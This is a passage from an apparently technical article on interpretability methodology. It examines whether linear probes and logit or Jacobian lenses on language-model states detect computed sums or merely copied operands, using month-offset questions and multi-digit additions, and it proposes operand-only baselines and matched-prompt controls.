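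The losses are worst for the highest sums. Accuracy is 68.1% for sums from 13 to 24 and 30.8% for sums from 25 to 36, so the share of prompts in the higher group falls from 27% to 13%.

Filtering also leaves some answers more common than others. In the full grid, each month is the answer 24 times. December is the answer eleven times without a wrap-around, but January never is, because no sum is as low as 1. If the model's accuracy were uniform within each of the three ranges of sums, about 12 of the remaining prompts would have the answer January and 19 or 20 would have December. The filtered prompts therefore need a new operand-only baseline, because chance is the right baseline only when every answer occurs equally often for each operand.

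Accuracy also depends on how the question is worded. For offsets within the first year, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered about 81% of the standard month questions, 51% of those about a birthday some months away, and 19% of those about the month in which a pregnant woman will give birth. A researcher who trained a probe on one wording and tested it on another would therefore be comparing different parts of the grid after filtering.

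Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the state such that exchanging their contents between two prompts changes the output in a predicted way. For each task, they drew 4,096 random pairs from the correctly answered prompts. In about a third of the correctly answered month prompts, the running sum is also the answer's number, which makes the search less able to distinguish a code for the sum from a code for the answer. Another experiment separates the two by moving the contents from month questions into plain additions, where sums of 3 and 15 produce different numbers even though both stand for March.

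Lan and colleagues had to be even more selective, as only 43 of 100 prompts passed the filter when they tested Llama-2-7B on word problems about months passing.

Thinning out the easy prompts would restore the balance while keeping the filter. But only 24 correct answers have sums above 24, so matching the original proportions would leave about 88 of the 188 prompts, a small set for training a probe. It seems better to keep every prompt and report scores for right and wrong answers separately, particularly because a model can form the correct sum and then fail to turn it into a month.

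### Reading a state in words

Some studies do without a trained probe and translate the state into vocabulary words. The logit lens, which a blogger called nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, borrows the last step of the model's own computation. In that step the model rescales its final state and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix *W*, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit lens does this to a state **h** from an earlier layer:

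$$\text{logit lens}(\mathbf{h})=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W\,\mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{h})\bigr)$$

The result is a ranking of tokens, roughly what the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

Early layers may represent a word differently from the last one, and the logit lens then produces gibberish. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with their Jacobian lens. They calculate how a small change in the state at position *t* and layer ℓ would change the final-layer state at the same position and all later ones. They then average this effect over positions and over a thousand prompts:

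$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\ell,t}}\right],\quad t'\ge t,\qquad \text{Jacobian lens}(\mathbf{h})=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell\,\mathbf{h})\bigr)$$

If *J* is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. A word ranks high in the Jacobian lens if, in an average context, the state would make the model more likely to write that word now or later.

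Neither lens is fitted to the sums in the prompts, so neither can learn to add the operands the way a linear probe can. But a month or number that appears in a lens's ranking may still be copied from the prompt. Lan and colleagues applied the logit lens to texts that give three people's birth months as February, March and April and stop just before the fourth. They were looking for the layer where the readout moves from the last month in the prompt to the next one. In GPT-2 Small, the right month usually appeared only after the feed-forward part of the tenth of twelve layers. A researcher who looked at an earlier layer and asked only whether a month was readable would have found April and might have mistaken it for progress towards the answer.

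### How three studies deal with echoes

Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models*, looked for intermediate results in Llama-3.2-3B. Their prompts have three operands from 1 to 9 and two operations, such as "2 + 3 * 3 =", where the intermediate result is 9 and the answer is 11. At each layer, they checked whether any of the logit lens's ten highest-ranked tokens matched the intermediate result, accepting spelled-out forms such as "eleven" and "eleventh". They report a match in 2,799 of 4,401 prompts (63.6%), but their results section describes this as a match with the top token, which is a stricter criterion than the top ten.

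They report no rate for wrong numbers, so the 63.6% is hard to interpret. When a model is about to write a number, many of the ten top-ranked tokens may be small numbers, and a randomly chosen small number could appear among them fairly often.

Some arithmetic prompts also contain the intermediate result as an operand. In expressions of the form *a* + *b* × *c*, the product equals one of the three operands in 159 of 729 cases (22%), mostly because *b* or *c* is 1. In *a* + *b* / *c* with a whole-number quotient, the quotient equals an operand in 111 of 207 cases (54%). In (*a* + *b*) × *c*, the intermediate result equals the final answer whenever *c* is 1, which is one case in nine. Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues do not report these cases separately. They also kept only correct answers, 4,401 out of 8,547, which probably changes the proportions.

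Their linear probes for the intermediate result had a high *R*² from the first layer on. This is also weak evidence that the model had computed the result, because an additive code for the operands would alone explain 88% of the variance in the product of two digits from 1 to 9.

Gurnee and colleagues take more care to rule out echoes in their experiments on Anthropic's Claude models. Many of their prompts require a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. For example, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" requires "spider", which the Jacobian lens shows in the middle layers. In another experiment, the prompt names two strategies, repeating a choice or switching, and only the one that fits the situation ranks high in the lens, whereas an echo would make both rank high.

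They also had the model copy an unrelated sentence, with or without an instruction to think about a topic or work out an expression such as 3² − 2 at the same time. When the model was told to work out that expression, the lens showed nine and then seven. Without an instruction, the target almost never appeared. However, merely mentioning a concept could make it appear in the lens nearly as strongly as telling the model to focus on it. Month questions necessarily mention a month, so a month that appears in the lens may come from the prompt.

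Their clearest arithmetic example is "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 answers correctly. The number 21 reaches the top of the ranking first, followed by 42 and then 49 at later layers. Since 21 and 42 appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, they can't have been copied from either. The chart tracks only the correct values, though. It would be useful to know how high 20 or 22 ranked at the same layers, because when the same model family counted the characters in a 40-character line, 39, 41 and 43 showed up near "forty".

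Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) include a wrong-answer control in *MicroLens*. They asked Google's Gemma-3-4B-it 400 questions with step-by-step reasoning and checked whether either lens ranked the final answer first anywhere in the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Each question also had at least one distractor, a plausible wrong answer of the same kind. If there were several, they counted the highest-ranked one.

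| Type of question | Correct answer ranked first (logit lens / Jacobian lens) | Distractor ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 89% / 92% | at most 5% |
| Two facts in a row | 39% / 43% | at most 5% |
| Several steps | 53% / 63% | at most 5% |
| Ordering puzzles | 7% / 5% | 16–20% |

In the ordering puzzles, the distractor is another object named in the prompt, and it ranked first more often than the answer did. The lens was probably picking up objects that the question had mentioned. Without this control, the answer's 7% might look like a faint sign of early reasoning.

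Zahedi and colleagues also avoided a coincidence like the October one. They asked for the capital of the country with the Sydney Opera House because Sydney isn't the capital, so the landmark's city could not be mistaken for the answer in the lens output. In a separate test on American cities and their state capitals, a wrong state was among the top five words at the last token for at most 16% of the questions at any layer. Their study has no arithmetic, and it too includes only correct answers, 258 of the 400. In the step-by-step questions, they checked whether the answer was readable early but didn't test whether the model used it.

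For the August question, good distractors for 14 would be its neighbours 13 and 15, the operands 6 and 8, and 2, which is both the difference between the operands and the number of the answer month. The same kinds of spelling should count for the distractors as for the right number. Both lenses read one token at a time, which is a problem when spelled-out numbers begin with the same word. In 35 of the 288 prompts, the offset and the running sum both begin with "twenty", as in twenty-one months after March, where the sum is twenty-four.

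The absence of 14 is weak evidence against a computed sum. Gurnee and colleagues found that number words were only weakly present in the Jacobian lens and that swapping them often did not change the answer. They suggest that the model may handle small numbers in a form that does not match the words for them.

### A repaired set of month questions

A better prompt set can start from the same grid. It is safer to train on all 288 prompts and report scores separately for the 148 clear prompts and the 140 colliding ones, each with its own operand-only baseline. Deleting the colliding prompts would unbalance the grid, much as filtering by correctness does.

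The set also needs questions that separate the sum from the answer and from the operands. These six are an example:

| Question | Sum or difference | Answer | Change from the first question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven months after June | 13 | January | – |
| Nine months after April | 13 | January | New operands, same sum and answer |
| Nineteen months after June | 25 | January | New offset and sum, same answer |
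| Seven months before June | −1 | November | Only the operation |
| Seventeen months before June | −11 | January | Same answer by subtraction |
| Seven hours after 06:00 | 13 | 13:00 | Same sum, new answer |

A code for the sum should be the same in the first two questions and different in the third, while a code for the answer month should be the same in all three. The hour question is included because a given sum always leads to the same answer month, so a researcher needs a cycle of another length to pair one sum with two different answers.

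The sums from 13 to 25 allow the most comparisons like the one between the first two questions, because each comes from twelve different pairs of operands. The third question forms a minimal pair with the first if the tokenizer keeps "seven" and "nineteen" as single tokens.

Questions with "before" have their own coincidences. Offsets of 6, 12, 18 and 24 are useless for comparing answers, which reduces the 148 clear prompts to 133. If the offset is smaller than the prompt month's number, subtracting it from that number directly gives the answer's number, as in two months before June, which is April (6 − 2 = 4). In twelve prompts, the answer's number equals the offset, as in three months before June, which is March.

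Before relying on these twins, a researcher would have to check that the model can answer them. Feucht and colleagues left backward questions out of their study, so the accuracies they report for Llama-3.1-8B apply only to counting forward. If the model were much worse at "before" questions, keeping only the pairs in which it answers both questions correctly would unbalance the grid again.

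## Are the operands still present where the sum is probed?

The operand-only baseline matters only if the model's state at the probed token still contains the operands. The last token of the August question comes after both "six" and "August", so attention can copy them there, but it might not.

The state at the last token almost certainly keeps some trace of the operands. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that a standard language model almost surely gives different prompts different states at the last token. Exceptions exist only for parameter values that random initialisation and training have zero probability of reaching. They also made billions of comparisons between prompts in six models and found no two identical states. So changing "August" to "July" changes the last state too, but the theorem sets no minimum size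 for that change. Their method for recovering the prompt needs the states at every position, and they leave recovery from the last state alone to future work.

A state can therefore hold a number that no available probe can read. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In principle the messages reveal the opponent's plans, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from them. Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a set *V* of permitted predictors:

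$$I_V(\mathbf{h}\to s)=H_V(s)-H_V(s\mid\mathbf{h})$$

Here *H*_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor in *V* can reach, without the state in the first term and with it in the second. If *V* contains every possible predictor, the result is the ordinary mutual information. If *V* contains only linear regressions with a fixed Gaussian error, it is *R*² times the variance of the target. This quantity is one way to define the "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues left open. Unlike mutual information, this quantity can increase through computation, for example when someone decrypts a message.

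The amount of training data also matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) therefore measures how much information a rational agent could extract with only partial knowledge of the true distribution, which is all anyone has when training a probe on a few hundred prompts.

### Ten copies of one question

The gap between a value being present and a probe being able to read it is clearest for the simplest value, a digit copied from the question. Shalev Merin (preprint, November 2026) discovered this when a check failed. A probe at the last token of some word problems should have been able to find the last digit of the largest number in the question, but it scored 40.8%, exactly the rate of always guessing the most common digit.

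The follow-up used two Qwen2.5 models (1.5B and 7B) and two Ouro models (1.4B and 2.6B). The Ouro models run the same stack of layers up to four times. Shalev Merin took 77 questions from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, picked a multi-digit number in each, and made ten copies of the question that differed only in that number's last digit. Some questions supplied two of these families of ten copies, each varying a different number, for a total of 137 families. Each prompt began with four solved problems and ended in "Answer:".

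One can write the state at the last token, for question *q* with digit *d*, as

$$\mathbf{h}_{q,d}=\mathbf{c}_q+\mathbf{g}(d)+\mathbf{r}_{q,d}$$

The first term is common to all ten copies of the question, the second is what the digit contributes in every question, and the third is whatever the digit does in this question alone. Subtracting the mean of the ten copies gives

$$\mathbf{h}_{q,d}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_q=\mathbf{g}(d)-\bar{\mathbf{g}}+\mathbf{r}_{q,d}-\bar{\mathbf{r}}_q$$

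and **c**_q is gone. That term is the main obstacle for an ordinary probe. In Ouro-1.4B, the spread among the ten copies of a question was only 5% to 7% of the spread between questions.

The subtraction can't create a digit code by itself, because the mean doesn't depend on which of the ten copies has which digit. Shalev Merin also tested the probe only on question templates absent from its training data, where it could not rely on **r**. To succeed there, it needs a **g**(*d*) that the questions share. The theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues doesn't guarantee a shared **g**(*d*), since it would also hold if the digit had a different effect in every question.

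The next table shows the share of digits each probe identified at the last prompt token, where chance is 0.10. Ranges are across layers or loops, with averages in brackets where applicable.

| Model | Family mean subtracted | Ordinary probe | Ordinary probe, 5,249 training questions | Ordinary probe, 45,249 training questions | Family mean subtracted, same test questions as the two columns before |
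|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B | 0.92–0.97 | 0.15–0.23 | 0.36 | – | 0.96 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 0.72–0.92 (0.79) | 0.14–0.17 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.75–0.98 (0.88) | 0.12–0.14 | 0.19 | – | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.58–0.99 (0.85) | 0.13–0.27 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The digit is present in all four models, but an ordinary probe barely detects it. The Ouro-1.4B experiment was exploratory, but Shalev Merin pre-registered the repeats in the other three models. Both Qwen models passed. Ouro-2.6B's average of 0.79 just missed the required 0.80, so its result counts as mixed.

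Because 77 questions may be too few to train a probe, Shalev Merin also gave each model one prompt for each of 6,249 GSM8K questions, with a random last digit in one number, and held out 1,000 for testing. For the two larger models, the training set also included 40,000 questions from another collection, Orca-Math. The best ordinary probe then reached 0.52 at the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B, but no more than 0.29 at the other layers tested. The last doubling of the training data added less than 0.01 on the GSM8K test questions but between 0.014 and 0.018 on Orca-Math test questions, so training questions closer to the test questions might help more. The table's figures for these larger runs slightly favor the ordinary probe, because Shalev Merin chose its best layer using the test questions.

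The digit is hard to read because changing it moves the model's state only slightly. Questions vary a great deal along the directions that the digit uses, but they vary about as much along those used by words that are easier to read. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shalev Merin replaced the digit with one of ten random words. The word moved the state much further than the digit did, and the ordinary probe could identify it with an accuracy of 0.24 to 0.74, against 0.12 to 0.14 for the digit. This is partly because the model's input vectors for the ten digits are only about half as far apart as those for random words. Results were similar in the larger Qwen model. In Ouro-2.6B, the words also moved the state along directions in which questions vary less, so size can't be the whole explanation there.

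These results don't provide a way to read the digit in a new prompt, because subtracting the mean requires the states of all ten copies, and anyone who can make the copies already knows the digit. Subtracting just one other copy, always with the same reference digit, still gave accuracies from 0.65 to 0.90 across the four models, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the full mean. But even this requires a matching prompt, so the method can only test whether the digit is present.

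### Traces of words that play no part in the answer

In these families the answer usually changes with the digit, so the probe might have been reading the answer, or some step towards it. To check, Shalev Merin added an irrelevant sentence about a nearby park with 43 benches and varied the 43. In Ouro-1.4B, subtracting the family mean made the varied digit readable at 0.96 to 1.00. The first token of the model's answer changed in at most 2.6% of the families, so the probe can't have been reading the answer in progress. A probe trained on numbers that the problem needed could also read the irrelevant ones, at 0.78 to 0.97, so the model encodes both in much the same way.

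The same was true when the benches became red or some other colour. The probe scored 0.99 to 1.00 at identifying the colour word, while an ordinary probe scored 0.19 to 0.40.

The trace seems to encode which token was in the prompt but little about its numerical value. If the digits lay in order along one direction, a probe would tend to confuse 6 with 5 or 7. But the probe's wrong guesses were on average 3.8 away from the true digit, about the same as the 3.7 expected from random wrong guesses.

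Every token that Shalev Merin varied left a trace, which weakens a common inference from probe accuracy. Kudo and colleagues, in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024), take high accuracy to suggest that the model has "already computed" the value at that position. If the operands are also present there, the probe may have computed the value from them. But the probe would have to be able to read them, and an ordinary probe that identifies an operand's last digit with 0.15 accuracy can't add two such digits. In varied word problems, copied operands are therefore a weaker explanation for a successful probe than their presence suggests, at least for the units digit of a sum. They could still explain how a probe recovers the sum's rough size, but Shalev Merin's digit scores don't settle this.

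Subtracting the family means removes that protection. It brings out the operands along with a faint sum, which makes an operand-only baseline even more necessary.

### Probes that fail on a digit that is there

In Ouro-1.4B, an ordinary probe's ability to identify a digit dropped quickly with distance from the digit's token. The probe was perfect at that token. One token later it succeeded about half the time, and only early in the first loop. From three tokens on, it was at chance. Yet at the last prompt token, much further away, the family comparison scored 0.92 or better at identifying the digit.

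Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a similar drop in two Llama models. They trained linear probes to predict the tokens just before a given position. At the last token of a name or a long word, such as the "Wars" in "Star Wars", the probes stopped recovering the earlier tokens within the first few layers. The paper describes this as forgetting or erasure. Shalev Merin's result suggests that the earlier tokens may still be present but too faint to detect with a probe applied to one prompt at a time. Testing matched copies of the same names would distinguish between these explanations.

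Zhu and colleagues probed LLaMA-2-7B on addition problems. Their probes could read either input number at every later token, though less accurately at the last one. They suggest that the model may discard its inputs once it has the result, but the drop in accuracy is equally compatible with a model that keeps both numbers and adds other information.

Shalev Merin's re-examination of Kudo and colleagues contains a more direct case. The problems Kudo and colleagues use give two digits whose sum or difference is the intermediate result. When Shalev Merin ran their kind of probe on Qwen2.5-7B at the last prompt token, it identified the first digit with 0.59 accuracy and the second with 0.998. With matched prompts, the first digit was readable there with 1.00 accuracy. The 90% threshold that Kudo and colleagues use would therefore count the first digit as missing from a state that holds it, which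 makes the threshold a poor guide to whether the model had already formed the intermediate result. Shalev Merin made this particular comparison after the fact, without a pre-registered rule.

### Bare additions and month questions

An ordinary probe does not have this trouble with bare questions like "What is 247 plus 580?" At the last token of these prompts in Ouro-1.4B, it could read the last digits of both operands at 0.96 to 1.00. The prompts differ only in their numbers, so they are in effect one large family, and **c**_q is the same for all of them and does not need to be subtracted.

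A computed sum is most easily confused with copied operands in the most tightly controlled experiments, because keeping the wording fixed makes both operands easy for a probe to read. The 288 month questions all use a single wording, so a probe can very likely read operands such as "six" and "August" at the end of each question. Feucht and colleagues found by intervention that Llama-3.1-8B has both operands at the last token before the MLP of layer 18, and that the offset arrives at that token at layer 15.

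Varying the wording would hide the operands better, but it might hide a computed sum too. The only evidence on this comes from five small transformers that Shalev Merin trained from scratch on modular arithmetic. At the token where these models held a computed value, an ordinary probe read it at 0.99 to 1.00, as well as the family comparison did. But the wording of those prompts didn't vary, so the results don't show how well a probe would read a computed sum in a word problem. The question is still open for pretrained language models. It's also unclear how a token's identity reaches the last position and whether models larger than 7B behave the same way.

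Shalev Merin's experiments include no month questions, and adapting the method to them takes some care. The natural family of questions would keep the offset fixed and vary the month across all twelve. Suppose the state held only the running sum, as a multiple of one direction. With an offset of six, August gives 14 and the family average is 12.5, so subtracting the average leaves 1.5. With an offset of nine, August gives 17 and the average is 15.5, which again leaves 1.5. Because August would leave the same remainder at every offset, a probe would appear to have found the prompt month in a state that held only the sum.

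Including a second month that plays no part in the calculation would help, as the park benches did. For example, the prompt could say the library opened in May before asking for the month six months after August. A researcher could train a probe on families that vary "May" and test it on families that vary "August". If the probe succeeded, the state would hold the prompt month in the same form as a month that was not part of the calculation. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the model may represent a month differently when the calculation requires it.

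## Which baselines show that a probe reads more than the operands?

At the end of a bare month question, a probe can very likely read both "six" and "August". Its score for the running sum is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the same probe would score on the operands alone.

### Building the operand-only baseline

Shalev Merin's procedure carries over to the 288 month questions in four steps:

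1. Encode the offset as a one-hot list of 24 numbers and the prompt month as a one-hot list of 12, and join the two. "Six months after August" becomes 36 numbers with ones in places 6 and 32.
2. Train the same kind of probe on these lists, with the same target, the same training and test prompts, and the same way of choosing the penalty on large weights.
3. Score this probe with the metric used for the probe on the model's state.
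4. Subtract the second score from the first. The difference is the model's excess over its operands.

With the best weights, a linear probe on the joined list, written **o** below, can do at least as well as on any other additive operand code, but training may not find those weights. A one-hot list doesn't encode that seven comes after six, so the probe has to learn about each number separately. If the model copies the operands as positions on a line, a probe may learn to add them from fewer examples. With a small training set, it is safer to run a second baseline that encodes the operands as plain numbers, and to keep the higher score.

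The baseline must also include everything else the state could be copying. Some of Shalev Merin's word problems have the answer *a* + *b* − *c*, and the probe reads the state at the tens digit of the answer. That digit depends on whether the units digits produce a carry or a borrow, so it contains some information about *a* + *b*. In one set of problems, adding the carry and borrow to the baseline cut the sum's lead over the best competing combination from 0.075 to 0.048.

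### The link to conditional probing

Shalev Merin describes this baseline as a case of conditional probing, which Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced in *Conditional Probing* (2021). It extends the usable information that Xu and colleagues defined. Conditional probing asks how much the state adds for a probe that already has the baseline information:

$$I_V(\mathbf{h}\to s\mid\mathbf{o})=H_V(s\mid\mathbf{o})-H_V(s\mid\mathbf{o},\mathbf{h})$$

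The probe receives only the operand codes in the first term, and the operand codes concatenated with the state in the second. If the state is an additive operand code, adding it does not improve a linear probe, so the difference is zero.

The excess compares the operand codes with the state on its own. Measured in cross-entropy, it equals

$$H_V(s\mid\mathbf{o})-H_V(s\mid\mathbf{h})=I_V(\mathbf{h}\to s\mid\mathbf{o})-\bigl[H_V(s\mid\mathbf{h})-H_V(s\mid\mathbf{o},\mathbf{h})\bigr]$$

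The bracketed term is what the operand codes would add to the state. This term can't be negative for the best probes, so the excess can understate the conditional gain but not overstate it.

Suppose a model's state encodes only whether the answer to a month question wraps past December. With offsets from 1 to 12, linear regression on the operands explains none of the variance in the answer month's number, and regression on the wrap-around fact explains a third of it. Regression on both explains all of it, because the answer is *n* + *m*, minus 12 if it wraps. The excess in *R*², which compares the state alone with the operands alone, is therefore 0.33, while the conditional gain, which measures what the state adds to the operands, is 1. The difference between the two measures matters most in varied word problems, where the state encodes the operands too weakly for an ordinary probe to read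 but the baseline receives their exact values. The drawback of the conditional version is that its second probe has thousands more inputs than its first, so it can overfit more easily.

This example also shows that a state can contribute a great deal to predicting the answer month without holding the running sum, so a positive result doesn't establish that the state holds the sum.

### What an excess of 0.38 establishes

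Shalev Merin measured the excess in Qwen2.5-7B on the two-step problems of Kudo and colleagues, in which the intermediate result is the sum or difference of two digits. The scores are accuracies.

| Position of the probe | Full written chain | Short written chain | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the equation for the intermediate result | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.38 |
| Last prompt token | +0.14 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
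| Just before the answer | – | – | +0.27 |

At every position, the state contains more than copies of the digits, but Shalev Merin labels these results only "combined". Such an excess means that some part of the state depends on both operands jointly, though that part may not be their sum.

Joint dependence can arise even when the model is only copying. Suppose one attention head copies both "six" and "August" to the last token. A head has a fixed total of attention to distribute, so its output there is roughly

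$$p\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{six}}+(1-p)\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{August}}$$

The share *p* usually depends on the two words. When it does, the output is no longer a function of the offset plus a function of the month, even though the head has only mixed the operands and has not computed their sum.

On bare additions in the looped model Ouro-1.4B, the sum of the units digits (modulo 5) had an excess of 0.372 at the last prompt token. This alone does not show that the model computed the sum, because the difference of the digits had a higher excess, 0.463, even though no question asked for it.

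### Random labels, random numbers and earlier positions

The best-known control for probes comes from Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They give each word a fixed random label, train the same kind of probe to predict that label, and subtract the accuracy on this control task from the accuracy on the real task. A large difference shows that the probe isn't simply memorising a label for each word.

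For a sum, the natural random-label control gives each pair of operands a random label. A state that holds only copies of the operands passes this control, as explained earlier, and a state that holds a computed sum can fail it. Shalev Merin probed Qwen2.5-7B one token before it wrote the intermediate result, which the model got right in 91% of prompts. The probes read the sum, the difference and four random functions of the two digits with 0.99 to 1.00 accuracy. The random-label control would therefore not have singled out the intermediate result, even though the model was about to write it.

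Random labels are more useful when they are assigned to sums instead of pairs of operands. A researcher could assign a random number to each running sum from 2 to 36 and train a regression probe to predict it. Six months after August and seven months after July would still share a target, but the targets for 13, 14 and 15 would be in no particular order. Across the 288 questions, a code that only adds separate contributions from the two operands can explain on average about 6% of the variance in such a target, though it can explain 100% of the variance in the running sum itself. Only success would be informative, because the probe could also fail on a model that holds a computed sum as a position on a line.

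Zhu and colleagues used a random number as their control. For each addition problem, they drew a third number with as many digits as the two operands and trained probes to predict it. The probes for the operands consistently had smaller errors. This is a good control for number length, and it shows that the state holds more about the operands than their length. But it would not distinguish a computed sum from copies of the operands, because a probe could use either to predict the sum more accurately than the random number.

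They also tried to read the second operand at positions before it appeared in the prompt. The errors there were about as large as for the random number, as expected, because the model processes the prompt from left to right and has no information about the operand yet. This comparison is misleading for a sum. In "What month is six months after August?", a probe at the word "after" has access only to the offset, which gives an *R*² of about 0.80 for the running sum. At "August", the score can rise to 1.00 simply because the second operand is now available.

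### How many labels can a linear probe memorise?

Llama-3.1-8B's states have 4,096 entries, far more than the 288 month prompts. Stack the 288 states as the rows of a matrix *H*. If no state is a weighted sum of the others, then for any list of labels **y** the weights

$$\mathbf{w}=H^{\top}(HH^{\top})^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

satisfy *H***w** = **y** exactly. Without a penalty on large weights, a linear probe therefore fits the running sums perfectly on its training prompts, and it would fit 288 random numbers just as well. A classifier can do the same by solving this equation once for each candidate answer.

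An exact additive operand code is an exception, because its states span at most 24 + 12 − 1 = 35 dimensions. But even a tiny joint component can raise the number of dimensions to 288, and a probe with large enough weights can amplify that component. Reducing the states to 256 dimensions first, as Shalev Merin's standard probe does, would not solve the problem with so few prompts, because regression on 256 dimensions explains on average 256/287, or 89%, of the variance of random labels on its training data.

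Testing on other prompts exposes this kind of memorisation only if the probe wasn't trained on the same pairs of operands. If it was trained on six and August in other wordings, an arbitrary code for that pair is enough to get a new wording right. The re-test of Kudo and colleagues' problems has this weakness, because every family of prompts contains every permitted pair of digits. Part of the excess of 0.38 may therefore come from memorised pairs.

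The remedy is to split the data by operand pair, so that all wordings of a pair, such as six and August, fall in the same set, either training or test. An arbitrary vector for a test pair then doesn't help the probe, because that vector was not in the training data. The sums from 13 to 25 are the best source of test pairs, as each comes from twelve pairs. Holding out two pairs per sum leaves ten for training, and six rounds would test all 156 pairs. Each round should spread its 26 test pairs as evenly as possible over the months and offsets.

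Holding out operand pairs suits a probe that regresses the running sum onto a circle of period 10, because the regression has no categories and its operand-only baseline shifts only slightly. The split is unsuitable for a classifier of the answer month, since that classifier's operand-only baseline falls below chance when a combination is missing from training. Beating the baseline on held-out pairs is stronger evidence than beating it on held-out wordings, though a regular mixture of the operands, such as the products of their Fourier features, can still generalise to new pairs.

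### Does failure at an early layer show that a probe isn't adding?

The argument of Sun and colleagues that their probes weren't adding rests on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B. Probes for the first digit of the sum did badly there, although small neural networks could read the digits of both three-digit operands with these accuracies:

| | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operand | 0.950 | 0.883 | 0.950 |
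| Second operand | 0.983 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

A rough calculation suggests that the operands can be decoded at layer 5 accurately enough to add. The first digit of the sum depends mostly on the operands' hundreds and tens digits. On evenly drawn problems with three-digit operands and a sum below 1,000, someone who knew only the two hundreds digits would get the first digit right 57% of the time, and knowing the tens as well would raise that to 96%. If the reading errors at layer 5 are independent, adding the decoded digits would give the right first digit about nine times in ten, close to what the sum probes achieved in the deep layers. The probes at layer 5 therefore had enough information to find the first digit but did not learn to add the operands. This supports Sun and colleagues against the simplest version of the worry, that a flexible probe will add operands wherever it finds them.

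The comparison doesn't show that the deep layers hold a sum, because the operand probes had an easier task. Each operand probe learned from labels for a single digit, while a sum probe had to learn which digits mattered and how to combine them from 560 first-digit labels. If a later layer arranged the same operands more conveniently, for example as two positions on a line, the probe could add them with only a few weights. Models do rearrange numbers this way. In LLaMA-2-7B, Zhu and colleagues found that a linear probe at the first layer recovered little more than an operand's length, but at layer 10 its predictions were close to the actual value. However, they probed at the operand's last digit, not at the end of the prompt.

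One of Sun and colleagues' results counts against this particular rearrangement. If the states held accurate linear copies of both operands, linear regression could find the sum's first digit by computing (*a* + *b*)/100 − 0.495 and rounding. But linear regression failed at every layer to predict the digit the model was about to write. This isn't conclusive, because the regression may have overfitted. The states have more entries than there were training problems, and the penalty on large weights was mild.

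Two more measurements would help settle the question. The first is an operand-only baseline, a probe trained on one-hot digits or plain numbers from the same 560 problems. If it can't learn the first digit from so few examples, the deep-layer probes are less likely to have learned to add. If it can, the failure at layer 5 probably comes from how that layer encodes the operands, and later layers may still just rearrange them into a form that is easier for a probe to add. The second measurement compares probe accuracy on the problems the model answers correctly with accuracy on those it gets wrong, which each make up half the data. A probe that relies on the model's own calculation would be expected to do worse where the model fails, but there is no reason to expect this if the probe is adding copies of the operands.

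### Raw sums and carries in *The Shape of Addition*

*The Shape of Addition* makes a stronger claim from probe scores. Qwen3-4B adds three ten-digit numbers, and logistic probes read its last layer just before it writes one of the middle digits. The probes identify the last digit of the raw sum (the total of the three digits in that column) with 98.60% accuracy, and the input carry (0, 1 or 2, from the columns to the right) with 96.84%. The paper takes these scores as support for a geometric picture in which states with the same raw sum form a continuous thread and the carry determines their position along it.

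The main text compares the scores for different targets but gives no operand-only baseline. One can be calculated, and it differs greatly between the two quantities.

Copies of the operands are enough to predict the carry almost perfectly. A probe that has only the three digits in the next column to the right can predict a carry of 0 if they add up to 8 or less, 1 if they add up to 9 to 18, and 2 above that. These are successive ranges of a sum, so a logistic probe can learn them from an additive code. The rule fails only in cases where the answer depends on a carry from further right. If the three carry values are equally common, as in the paper's balanced test data, the rule is right 95.6% of the time. Copies of the digits in one more column would raise this above 99%. The reported accuracy of 96.84% is therefore what we would expect if the model had merely copied nearby digits.

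The last digit of the raw sum returns to 0 after 9, so a softmax probe on an additive code of the three digits would stay at chance (10%). The score of 98.60% shows that the state holds more than copies of those digits.

The probe may not be reading a stored raw sum, however. The last layer also holds the digit that the model is about to write, which a probe reads with 98.81% accuracy. That digit is the raw sum plus the carry, with any ten dropped, so a probe could recover the raw sum by subtracting the carry from the digit. A linear probe with one-hot codes for both can get at least 27 of the 30 combinations right (90%), missing only those where the subtraction goes below zero. The carry would have to be the one that the model used, even when it was wrong. The model wrote about 14% of its digits incorrectly, and subtracting the true carry from a wrong digit gives the wrong raw sum. A fair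 baseline for the raw sum would therefore include the output digit and the carry as well as the operands.

### Is the sum's representation its own?

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, approach the problem from the other side. They remove the operands from the state and examine what is left. Three models (GPT-J 6B, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B) add or multiply numbers from 0 to 99, and the tests use only the state at the final equals sign and only problems that the model answers correctly. Each test applies to one "cell", meaning one concept (such as the sum, a carry or an operand's digit) in one model, task and layer, under one of three ways of preprocessing the states. It has four stages:

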